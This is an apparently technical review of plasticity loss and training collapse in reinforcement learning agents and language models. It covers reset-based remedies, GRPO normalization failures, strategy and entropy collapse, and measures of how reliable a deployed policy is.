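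Grieco and colleagues argue that remedies such as L2 work by keeping the policy's standard deviation $\sigma$ from shrinking. This cannot explain the results of Juliani and Ash, whose agents chose among a few discrete actions and had no $\sigma$. In continuous control, though, resetting $\sigma$ is a good repair to try first because it leaves every weight of the network unchanged. After a joint of the simulated robot arm locked, agents with a reset $\sigma$ solved the changed task within 100 training iterations.

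### The price of a reset

A newly reset policy performs like an untrained one. For SAC on a simulated cheetah, this drop in performance lasted only a few thousand steps, which hardly matters in simulation, but a physical robot could fall or hit someone in that time.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, measured the danger of resets in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous states. Each violation adds to a cost, which a separate network, the safety critic, learns to predict. Plain resets raised returns slightly, but the cost rose sharply because the resets also erased the safety critic, and the agent went back to states it had learned to avoid.

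Reset Deep Ensemble (RDE) trains several agents, usually two, on the same replay buffer and resets them in turn. At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each. The program then picks an action at random, giving those with higher estimates a greater chance. A newly reset agent usually proposes poor actions, so they are rarely chosen until it has learned something. In Safety Gym, the choice also favours actions predicted to lead to fewer safety violations. On all three tasks, with five runs each, RDE earned higher returns than plain resets, with far fewer safety violations during training.

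How much resets improve ordinary scores depends on how many updates the agent makes per step of play. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on 26 Atari games, scaling scores so that DQN with one update per step scored 1. With four updates per step, DQN scored 1.07, plain resets 1.35 and RDE 1.42. With one update per step, plain resets lowered the score to 0.85, while RDE stayed at about 0.99. Resets mostly hurt an agent that has little plasticity to regain. RDE also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of agents.

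RDE only makes it unlikely that an untrained network acts. AltNet, by Maheshwari and colleagues, prevents this except at the start of training. It uses two networks. One acts and learns, while the other learns from the first one's experience without acting. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets all the acting network's weights and the two networks swap roles.

In tests on four simulated bodies, with ten runs per setting, AltNet avoided the drops in score that follow resets. RDE's score still dropped sharply with one update per step. Averaged over training, AltNet's returns were about 38 percent higher than SAC's, 12 percent higher than with plain resets and 6 percent higher than RDE's. The 95 percent confidence intervals of AltNet and RDE overlapped on every body except the cheetah, so stability is a stronger reason than scores to prefer AltNet to RDE.

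AltNet also worked with PPO, where both networks learn from the acting network's latest experience. Over 10 million steps on the ant task, standard PPO improved and then declined, while AltNet reached nearly twice its score and stayed there. Plain resets made PPO's performance collapse each time because PPO has no replay buffer to relearn from.

These results don't establish that the handover is safe. Maheshwari and colleagues measured returns, not violations of safety constraints, so RDE has the only direct safety evidence here. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that a network's score fell dramatically when it learned from another's play without ever acting. AltNet's learner avoided this drop in the tests, perhaps because the networks take turns, but it would be sensible to test the learner in simulation before each handover. The resets also have to continue. When Maheshwari and colleagues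 stopped them after 400,000 steps on a running quadruped, performance declined.

### Repairing an agent that has already collapsed

Almost all of this evidence concerns prevention. L2, weight clipping and continual backpropagation acted from the start of training, and RDE and AltNet reset their networks on a schedule, whether or not anything was wrong. Juliani and Ash saw no policy collapse in their longer trial runs, so they tested how well PPO adapts to new tasks. None of these studies tried to repair a PPO agent whose features and score had both collapsed.

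The plasticity injection experiment comes closest to testing recovery from collapse, since it treated saved copies of agents that had stopped improving. But those agents still played reasonably well. Nikishin and colleagues successfully trained a fresh network on a failing agent's data, which amounts to a full reset. PPO can't use this method because it discards its data.

The costs are different for a collapsed agent. A reset is expensive for a competent agent because it destroys good behaviour, but a Phoenix agent that already plays at random has almost none to lose. The main question is whether the method reaches the damaged layer. If the last hidden layer of that actor is entirely dead but the earlier layers still work, the mechanisms imply the following:

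| Method | Likely effect on the dead layer |
|---|---|
| Reset of the output layer only | None, because its inputs are still zero |
| Reset of the last hidden layer and the output layer | Revives the layer and starts the policy afresh |
| ReDo | Revives the layer without changing the policy at first |
| Continual backpropagation | Revives it unit by unit |
| Injection that includes the last hidden layer | Adds a working copy beside the dead one |
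| Shrink-and-perturb | Uncertain, because part of the old weights remains |

Continual backpropagation would be slow at a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$. Replacing all 512 units would take about 100,000 updates, or 6.4 million steps of play at the standard Atari settings, though learning could resume after the first few replacements. Researchers could test these predictions with fairly little compute on the checkpoints that Moalla and colleagues published. As with continued training, they should compare the results with a fresh agent.

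Unlike these methods, rolling back to a checkpoint restores competent behaviour at once, and the agent loses only what it learned after the save. But the checkpoint also contains any damage that had already built up. On Phoenix, pre-activations grow long before the score falls, so a copy that plays well may be close to collapse. The causes of the collapse also remain if the training settings stay the same. With constant friction, the average score of 30 standard ants collapsed, so a single unlucky batch probably wasn't the cause. A second attempt from a checkpoint would probably fail too, even if training went somewhat differently.

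It therefore makes sense to combine rollback with a change in training, such as fewer epochs per batch, an L2 penalty or the PFO penalty on feature changes. The injection experiment on Phoenix supports this, since only the copies with added plasticity improved, but it used a DQN variant that had reached a plateau. Another option is distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the checkpoint. Igl and colleagues proposed it for agents that generalise poorly. It could recover most of the old behaviour without the old weights, if the engineers saved a checkpoint while the agent still played well.

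## Collapse in the reinforcement training of language models

Reinforcement training of language models often does without a critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as par. Each answer's advantage is its reward $R_i$ minus that average $\bar R$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

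$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

The clipped objective then applies this advantage to every token of the answer. In training on checkable rewards, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on the model's code. Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.)

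Reinforcement training runs of language models sometimes collapse after a period of apparent success. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a study of models trained to check mathematical proofs, describes occasional collapses in which accuracy dropped suddenly and the length of the answers changed sharply. Just before a collapse, the reasoning had often become visibly odd, though the verdict could still be correct. A model could show these changes in behaviour whether its features were ruined or intact. Most reported collapses of language models leave the same uncertainty, because the researchers usually measured rewards, text and token probabilities rather than the features themselves.

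### Rewarding an agent for being predictable

A bonus that looks too small to matter can destroy a GRPO agent. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent has 50 steps and earns 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Since success is rare early on, Wang added a common remedy for sparse rewards. At every step the agent predicts a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A program compares the prediction with what happens and gives it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus is the change in this score times a coefficient:

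$$r_t=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

The changes over an episode add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus cannot exceed 0.1, which seems safe next to a reward of 10.

The normalization removes this safety. In Wang's software, each step is a separate sample, and the average and standard deviation run over all steps of four attempts at the same task, up to 200 samples. Four samples are enough to see the problem. Suppose all attempts fail, one step improves the prediction score by 0.4, and the other three leave it unchanged:

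| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.004, 0, 0, 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

A correct answer and three wrong ones would get these same advantages. Cutting the bonus's coefficient tenfold also cuts the standard deviation tenfold, so the coefficient cancels. If one of the other rewards had been the reward of 10 for success, the standard deviation would have been about 5, and the 0.04 would have changed an advantage by less than 0.01. The bonus therefore dominates the advantages only in groups with no successful attempts. For the coefficient to cancel, the bonus must also vary more within the group than any other part of the reward, such as the small penalty for invalid actions.

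With 200 samples, an advantage can reach about 14. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed. These values showed no trend as the coefficient varied from 0.01 to 0.1, and all of those runs collapsed.

Further training then made the problem worse, because the agent learned to favour familiar, predictable situations and completed fewer tasks, so more groups contained only failures. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose to 34 percent by training step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 41 percent and fell to zero by step 65. The smallest model reached zero by step 30 without a clear early gain. By the end, all three predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps of each attempt without completing a task. Without the bonus, the three sizes finished at about 18, 43 and 45 percent success. The paper's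 title refers to an old puzzle about why minds that try to avoid surprise don't simply stay in a dark room.

Wang tried three ways of recovering:

- **More of the same training.** The smallest model trained for another 120 steps after its collapse and did not recover.
- **Annealing.** A 4-billion run lowered the coefficient gradually to zero. Its decline began around step 57, when the coefficient was still about 0.068. The last 30 or so steps were almost plain GRPO, and success stayed at zero.
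- **Switching the normalizer.** Wang took a 4-billion run that had been collapsed for 70 steps and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages shrank to about 0.1, as intended, but success was zero at all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps.

Two of these attempts changed the settings, so the failure is broader than the one Moalla and colleagues showed for PPO. But none of the attempts altered the weights directly or returned to a checkpoint saved before the decline.

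Three changes prevented the collapse. When the division by the standard deviation was left out from the start, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached 52 percent in the last evaluations of training, compared with 50 percent for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. Dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave 40 percent, as did removing the bonus quickly during the early gains. A variant of GRPO that kept the division also collapsed, while PPO with a critic did not. These results are strong evidence that the division is a necessary part of the failure, though most conditions had only one run and all the main comparisons used Qwen3 models.

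The collapse can be permanent without damaged features. Once the predictions are perfect, their score stops changing and the bonus is zero. Every attempt also fails, so the task reward is the same whichever actions the agent takes. The agent keeps collecting data but can learn almost nothing about the task from it. The policy had not lost its randomness either, since entropy rose again after the collapse in all three sizes.

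Wang tested internal knowledge most directly in a different environment, a synthetic world with hidden rules, where the smallest model barely learned the task. After training with one version of the bonus, the model answered 31 percent of questions about its surroundings correctly, compared with 40 percent after plain GRPO. This suggests some loss of knowledge, but the questions still test behaviour. A better test would be to train the collapsed ALFWorld agent on recordings of successful episodes. If it learned as quickly as a checkpoint from before the collapse, its features probably stayed usable throughout.

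One of Wang's other runs shows that a model can recover from what looks like a permanent collapse. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned the predictions through an ordinary supervised loss instead of a reward, two of three runs became stuck at zero. The third scored zero at three consecutive evaluations, then recovered without intervention and finished at 85 percent.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

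A model may also lose alternative ways of reasoning while its accuracy is still rising. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models for mathematics with RLVR and tracked pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Averaged over four benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The model therefore became more reliable on problems it could usually solve, but could no longer find some solutions it had found before training.

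The explanation starts from what one update does to another answer. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$ with respect to the model's weights. A small update on answer $j$, with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(i)\approx\eta\,A_j\,K_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=U_i\cdot U_j$$

This is the whole-network counterpart of the feature overlap that defeats PPO's clipping. When $K_{ij}$ is negative, reinforcing $j$ suppresses $i$.

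Computing $K_{ij}$ directly takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability on a fixed set of answers from the original model. The changes grew as training went on, and correct answers outside the current batch became less likely. They interpret the growing influence between problems as a sign that the model does not distinguish them well. Because the model trains on its own samples, most of the useful signal often comes from problems it already solves, and a solution it never samples is not directly reinforced.

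Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use the same overlaps to define a strategy. Two answers belong to the same strategy if updates on one reinforce the other and both respond in almost the same way to updates on every other answer in the sample. This definition matches human categories fairly well, even though it does not refer to the content of the answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, pairs of correct answers that used the same solution method had much larger overlaps than pairs that used different methods.

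Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and two versions that penalize moving away from a reference model. Under all five recipes, accuracy on AIME26 competition problems improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. The researchers call the cause strategy collapse and explain it with two theorems.

The first theorem implies that, under conditions that typical training settings meet, nearly all the probability for a given problem soon concentrates on a single strategy, as long as accuracy stays between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of one millionth and answers of a few thousand tokens, this happens after far fewer updates than an answer has tokens.

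The second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy. For $N$ test problems and accuracy $P$, the number must be at least proportional to $N^{P-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a small allowance for answers that happen to fit more than one problem. With 1,000 problems, raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the minimum by $1000^{0.2}$, or about 4. Training removes strategies until fewer than the minimum remain, and accuracy then falls.

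The claim that training concentrates on one strategy is more plausible than the claim that this ruins accuracy, because a model with one reliable method for each problem could in principle answer them all. The minimum is a count of strategies over the whole test set, so it rules out giving the same response to every problem, but it doesn't obviously rule out using one good method per problem.

Huang and colleagues also provide evidence from an intervention. They had another model suggest several solution strategies for each training problem, made the trained model explore all of them, and added a loss term that kept any one strategy from dominating. Runs with this treatment stayed stable where runs without it collapsed, and the gains reached 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. Because the treatment changes the prompts as well as the balance between strategies, the gains don't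 prove that lost strategies caused the original collapse.

Gradient overlap, which is also the basis of their warning index, is closer to a measure of the representation than accuracy is, but it can change when the representation does not. Overlap grows when features become collinear, but it may also grow merely because answers share more wording. Measuring feature rank at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

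### Broken tool calls with most of the skill intact

The best evidence that a language model can collapse without losing most of its abilities comes from research on tool use. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls several tools over a conversation. A model could earn the full reward only if it completed the whole interaction.

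Under plain GRPO, the reward of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct suddenly dropped, and the policy moved far from its starting point. The breakdown was visible in the model's use of special control tokens, which open a tool call, close it and end a turn. Tool calls and ordinary replies were well formed at first, but stray control tokens later appeared inside ordinary replies. In the end, most outputs opened a tool call and immediately ended the turn.

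Hao and colleagues then tested the models on ACEBench, a different benchmark with unfamiliar tools. They ran it once with the call format used in training and once with another format:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
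| Reinforcement alternating with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written reflections on earlier attempts | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The GRPO model failed completely in the format it was trained on but performed almost as well as before training in the other format. This rules out a general representation collapse like the one in Phoenix. The control tokens had become too probable in the training format, which hid an ability the model still had.

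The evidence is stronger for simple tasks than for long ones. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in the other format, the model scored zero both before and after training, so the test could not detect a loss. Hao and colleagues attribute GRPO's tendency to favour the control tokens to exploration without enough guidance on structure, but they did not establish the cause.

Mixing supervised examples into the training prevented the collapse. The best method raised the BFCL-V3 score from 3.5 to 25.75 but more than halved the score in the other format. Supervised training before reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5 but failed for Qwen3-1.7B, which ended at zero. Alternating the two kinds of training worked for both models. The results suggest first testing a collapsed model in a different format, which takes little effort, before concluding that it has lost the skill.

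### When all the answers are alike

Entropy collapse, the loss of randomness in a model's choice of tokens, can deprive GRPO of the differences between answers that it learns from. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated how quickly these differences disappear. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected variance of a 0-or-1 reward within a group of $g$ answers is

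$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With eight answers per group, each correct with probability $p$, the expected variance of the 0/1 rewards within a group is 0.219 at $p=0.5$ and 0.017 at $p=0.02$. A group with no correct answer gives no gradient. More than half of the groups have no correct answer once $p$ falls below 0.083, since $0.917^8\approx 0.5$, and about 85 percent have none at $p=0.02$.

To see how a model might get into this state, Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solved programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs and then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO, with three random seeds. More supervised training raised accuracy before GRPO but lowered the best result during it:

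| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The version with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement training was the worst starting point. In one run, its pass@10 dropped from 0.527 to 0.176 between steps 50 and 200, while its pass@1 fell to 0.02. Pass@10 then partly recovered under the same training, reaching 0.331 by step 400. Neither a penalty on moving away from the starting model nor softer targets in the supervised stage rescued this version.

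A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not collapse under the same procedure. Its initial pass@1 was at least 0.35, far above the range where collapse is a risk. The comparison supports the account but doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. The variance formula depends only on the success rate, and longer supervised training changes a model in many ways besides its entropy. In one seed, the 3.8-epoch version had more entropy than the 1.9-epoch and 2.9-epoch versions but performed worse than both.

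Aphale and Liu treat low entropy as a possible symptom of plasticity loss, partly because it is easier to measure than feature rank or dead units, but it cannot replace those measurements. In a Phoenix agent, a dead last layer blocks the gradient. When every answer fails in a GRPO run, there is almost no gradient, so even a healthy network would be just as stuck. Easier problems or examples of correct answers should in principle help the healthy network, but would do little for the dead layer.

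### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language-model training often uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. In Wang's experiments, vLLM generated the answers while separate software updated the weights. Even when both programs hold the same weights, differences in rounding or in the order of calculations can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists this disagreement among the practical problems of such training. The disagreement can be larger when the generator uses a compressed copy of the model. In models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, called experts, compression can also change which experts process a token.

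Clipping assumes that the ratio between the new and old probability of a token starts at 1. Suppose the generator gave a token probability 0.013 and the trainer gives it 0.010. With the generator's value as the old probability, the ratio starts at 0.77, which is outside a clip limit of 0.2 before any update. Engineers can instead have the trainer recompute the old probability. The ratio then starts at 1, but the answers still come from a policy that differs slightly from the one in training, and the objective no longer accounts for the difference.

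Small differences can also accumulate over an answer. If the generator's probability were 1 percent higher than the trainer's for each of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer would be about 21,000 times the trainer's. In practice many of the differences cancel, but they can add up more in long answers. One correction is to weight each sample by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's, usually with a cap on the weight so that a few samples don't dominate.

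Such a mismatch can destabilize a run even while the features are healthy, as with batch normalization in PPO. Comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens would reveal the mismatch, but measuring feature rank would not.

### Measuring the hidden states

Most direct evidence that representations narrow in language models comes from kinds of training other than reinforcement learning. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put models through several stages of further training and recorded their hidden states on the same 12,000 texts after each stage. They measured the effective rank as a fraction of the layer's width. For a four-unit layer, this value would be 1 if the hidden states varied equally in all four directions, and about 0.30 if one direction carried 97 percent of the variance and the others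 1 percent each. They also measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states, which rises as more of them point the same way.

To test plasticity, they gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| After this stage | Score on the stage's own task | Effective rank | Cosine similarity | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
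| Starting model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| Short return to general instructions | not given | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

The model improved at what it was trained on in each stage, but its hidden states became more alike and it learned the new task less well. The similarity between hidden states increased most in the middle and late layers.

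The short final stage restored about two fifths of the lost rank and a little more than two fifths of the lost score, so ordinary training on different data can reverse at least part of the damage. The result also suggests a link between rank and later learning, but the evidence is not firm. Rank fell as the number of stages grew, so other effects of long training could have lowered the score, and the final stage changed other things besides rank.

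The narrowing was also mild compared with the collapse on Phoenix. An effective rank of 0.58 still corresponds to hundreds of directions, while the worst Phoenix agents had almost none left. The formulas for effective rank differ, but not enough to explain that gap. Larger models seemed to narrow less. On a combined index of the symptoms, where higher is worse, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.41 on safety data and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 0.50.

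The stages in the table all used supervised examples, and another sequence in the study used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so none of them involved reinforcement learning on rewards. The results show that further training can narrow a language model's features and that this can accompany plasticity loss, but not that the narrowing causes the sudden failures seen under GRPO.

Hidden states can be measured during reinforcement training. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) already uses their effective rank as a measure of exploration. But a low rank or high similarity may not indicate collapse. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a method that rewards similar hidden states among correct answers to the same problem. Those answers lead to the same conclusion, so similar hidden states may be appropriate. Similarity becomes a problem when states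 that call for different answers merge. One could test for this by training a simple classifier to separate correct from incorrect answers using a collapsed model's hidden states, and comparing it with a classifier trained on those of a healthy checkpoint.

### Rolling back an entropy collapse

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of rescuing a training run by rollback. It trained a model with 9 billion weights to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. The training used RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers and does not divide by the standard deviation. For two answers with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30, the advantages are 0.50 and −0.50. If the rewards differ by only 0.02, the advantages are 0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give about 0.71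 and −0.71 in both cases, which would magnify small inconsistencies in the grading.

Late in training, entropy fell sharply and the agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of research steps. Scores stopped improving but did not crash, so this was an entropy collapse and not yet a performance collapse.

Entropy can fall because the agent has become confident for good reasons, so the rescue starts only when the average entropy has dropped by a set amount while the average answer score has barely changed, for several checks in a row. Tai and colleagues then restored the policy's weights and the optimizer's state from the checkpoint at step 20. They raised the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

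Training continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, the policy moved away from its reference model more slowly, and the agent did better than the original continuation on BrowseComp-V3, a test of visual web research. It scored 42.3 percent with 75 rounds of tool use and 35.7 percent with 50.

The method suits this kind of training because wasted steps take a lot of time. Each step used 512 attempts, which took about 25 minutes on average to generate after the first few steps. Rolling back lost little progress.

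The restarted run covered only five steps, or ten weight updates, too few to tell whether entropy would have collapsed again. It also changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and random variation between the two continuations could account for part of the difference. A useful comparison would include several restarts from step 20 with the old settings, with each change alone and with both changes, and would measure the hidden states as well as the entropy.

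## What collapse means for the reliability of a deployed policy

In a trust region, "trust" concerns how far an update can move the policy before the estimate of its improvement becomes unreliable. A user who trusts a policy expects it to act well in the situations it will meet, and a policy can meet either standard without meeting the other. The fully collapsed PPO agents of Moalla and colleagues stayed within their trust region because their policies had almost stopped changing, yet they played nearly at random. Probability ratios also strayed past the clip limit in agents that played well. A broken trust region helps explain how training went wrong, but only tests of the policy's behaviour can show whether a user should rely on it.

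### Measuring reliability

A reliable policy performs consistently well. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure consistency over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated trials of a finished policy. For each, they measure both the spread of ordinary results and the severity of the worst ones:

| What varies | Ordinary spread | Worst results |
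|---|---|---|
| Time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes in score | CVaR of the changes in score, and of the drawdown |
| Training run | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the final scores |
| Trial of a finished policy | Interquartile range across trials | CVaR across trials |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst outcomes:

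$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X\le q_\alpha\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value that separates the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest. Suppose a policy scores 100 in nine trials and 0 in the tenth. Its median is 100 and its interquartile range is 0, so it looks perfectly consistent, but its CVaR at 10 percent is 0.

Drawdown is the current score minus the highest score so far. If successive evaluations give 100, 400, 600, 580 and 90, the drawdowns are 0, 0, 0, −20 and −510. Of these measures, drawdown matches performance collapse most closely, because it also detects a large loss that builds up through many small drops.

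Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five continuous-control algorithms and to four DQN variants on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. The measures are still in use. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses three of them to compare ways of rewarding agents that defend computer networks.

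The measures have two limits when applied to collapse. First, an agent that scores zero in every trial is perfectly consistent, so consistency means little unless the score is also good. Second, repeated trials in the training environment do not show how a policy handles unfamiliar situations. A driving policy could pass a thousand trials in ordinary traffic and still fail in snow, so a reliability test also needs situations that training did not include.

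### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A policy with frozen weights always gives the same action probabilities for the same input. It may do worse if the world changes, but it can't collapse from further training because training has ended. However, the engineers may have saved it when it still performed well but already had some of the damage that precedes a collapse.

A policy that keeps learning after deployment can collapse while in use. If it learns by PPO, each batch comes from its own recent behaviour, so a bad update affects both what it does next and the data it learns from. Chan and colleagues point out that unpredictable performance during learning can be costly or even dangerous in real applications. In a simulator, the same instability mainly means engineers must save and evaluate copies of the policy more often.

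Many systems could fall between these cases, with engineers retraining a policy offline and occasionally releasing a new frozen version. Collapse can then ruin a retraining run, but it reaches users only if the collapsed policy passes evaluation.

### A controller that can no longer tell when to brake

Consider a driving controller that must brake when there is an obstacle ahead and accelerate when the road is clear. If its last hidden layer is dead, its output depends only on the biases, and it brakes with the same probability $p$ in both situations. Suppose there is an obstacle at 5 percent of its decisions, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is

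$$0.05\,p+0.95\,(1-p)=0.95-0.90\,p$$

which is highest when the controller never brakes. It then earns 0.95, while a healthy controller would earn 1. Training can still adjust the biases, so it could lead to exactly this policy. The average score would be only 5 percent below perfect although the controller drove into every obstacle. If obstacles appeared at one decision in a thousand, it would earn 0.999.

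If each crash from failing to brake is penalized by $c$, a controller that always accelerates earns $0.95-0.05c$, and one that always brakes earns 0.05. Once $c$ exceeds 18, always braking earns more, and the car stands still. A collapsed controller might instead behave like the collapsed Atari agents, whose actions were about equally likely. It would then brake at about half of its decisions, whether or not anything was in the way.

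A partial loss is harder to notice because it can leave the score unchanged. Suppose one live feature is 0.5 when there is an obstacle and −0.5 when there is none, and the log-odds of braking are this feature times a weight $d$. Braking for obstacles with probability 0.99 requires log-odds of about 4.6, so $d$ must be about 9.2. If the feature shrinks to ±0.005, a weight of 919 gives the same probabilities and the same score. But a disturbance that lowers the feature by 0.005 now cuts the probability of braking for an obstacle from 0.99 to 0.5, whereas it would barely change the probability in the healthy controller. The shrinkage makes the policy more fragile only if the network does not shrink the disturbance by the same factor.

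### The safety argument

The argument that collapse is a safety problem rests on four premises: the representation degrades before the score visibly falls, the average score can mask the damage in the meantime, the damage shows in unfamiliar states, and retraining may fail to correct it.

The first premise has good support. Moalla and colleagues found that their agents' representations deteriorated gradually throughout training. Zhang and colleagues also saw a measure combining several training signals drift before performance collapsed, though they identified this order only in hindsight. But the actor's rank also declined in two Atari games where the score held up. A falling rank is therefore a reason to test a saved policy more thoroughly, but only weak evidence that the policy is already unsafe.

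The last premise holds in a narrow sense. More of the same training did not restore the collapsed PPO agents, but engineers can also reset layers or return to a checkpoint. For a frozen policy, lost plasticity matters mainly if its owners want to train it further, because they may then need a new network.

The other two premises matter most for deployment, because they would allow a damaged policy to pass its tests.

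### Similar scores, different policies

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed how much an average can hide. They took 600 policies for a simulated ant, saved at ten points in each of 20 runs each of PPO, SAC and TD3. From each policy they produced 1,000 new ones, each by a single update on a different batch of data, and ran each new policy for 1,000 steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update.

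They then measured how often a single update ruins a policy. The left-tail probability is the share of updates that leave a return below half of the most common one:

$$\text{LTP}=P\big(0\le Y<\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the return after one update. If most updates lead to a return of about 4,000, every return below 2,000 counts as a failure. Policies with similar average returns had very different left tails. For some, roughly one update in ten led to such a failure.

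The failures were sudden. In a two-legged walker, the failing policy moved almost exactly like its successful neighbour until it misstepped and fell. A simulated cheetah instead got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Rahn and colleagues compared two policies for a one-legged hopper that had similar returns. The fragile policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but less stable, while the robust one stayed upright.

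They conclude that engineers should not simply deploy the final policy from a training run, because a more stable one may exist nearby in weight space. When they averaged the weights of two policies from the same run in varying proportions, the return almost never collapsed at any proportion, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. The return often collapsed when the two policies came from different runs.

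They also tested a filter that estimates the returns likely to follow a proposed update and rejects the update if the worst of them are too low. After only 40 gradient steps with TD3, it reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training did. The filter must evaluate many policies for each update, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. *Moments Matter* (2026) looks for a way to achieve similar stability with less computation.

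This is strong evidence that averages can hide fragility, but weaker evidence about frozen policies, which no longer receive updates. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy that withstands small changes to its weights may also withstand unexpected conditions in use, but their experiments changed only the weights. The risk is more direct if engineers compress a network before release, because compression changes the weights slightly. Rahn and colleagues did not measure feature rank, so their fragile policies may have had healthy features.

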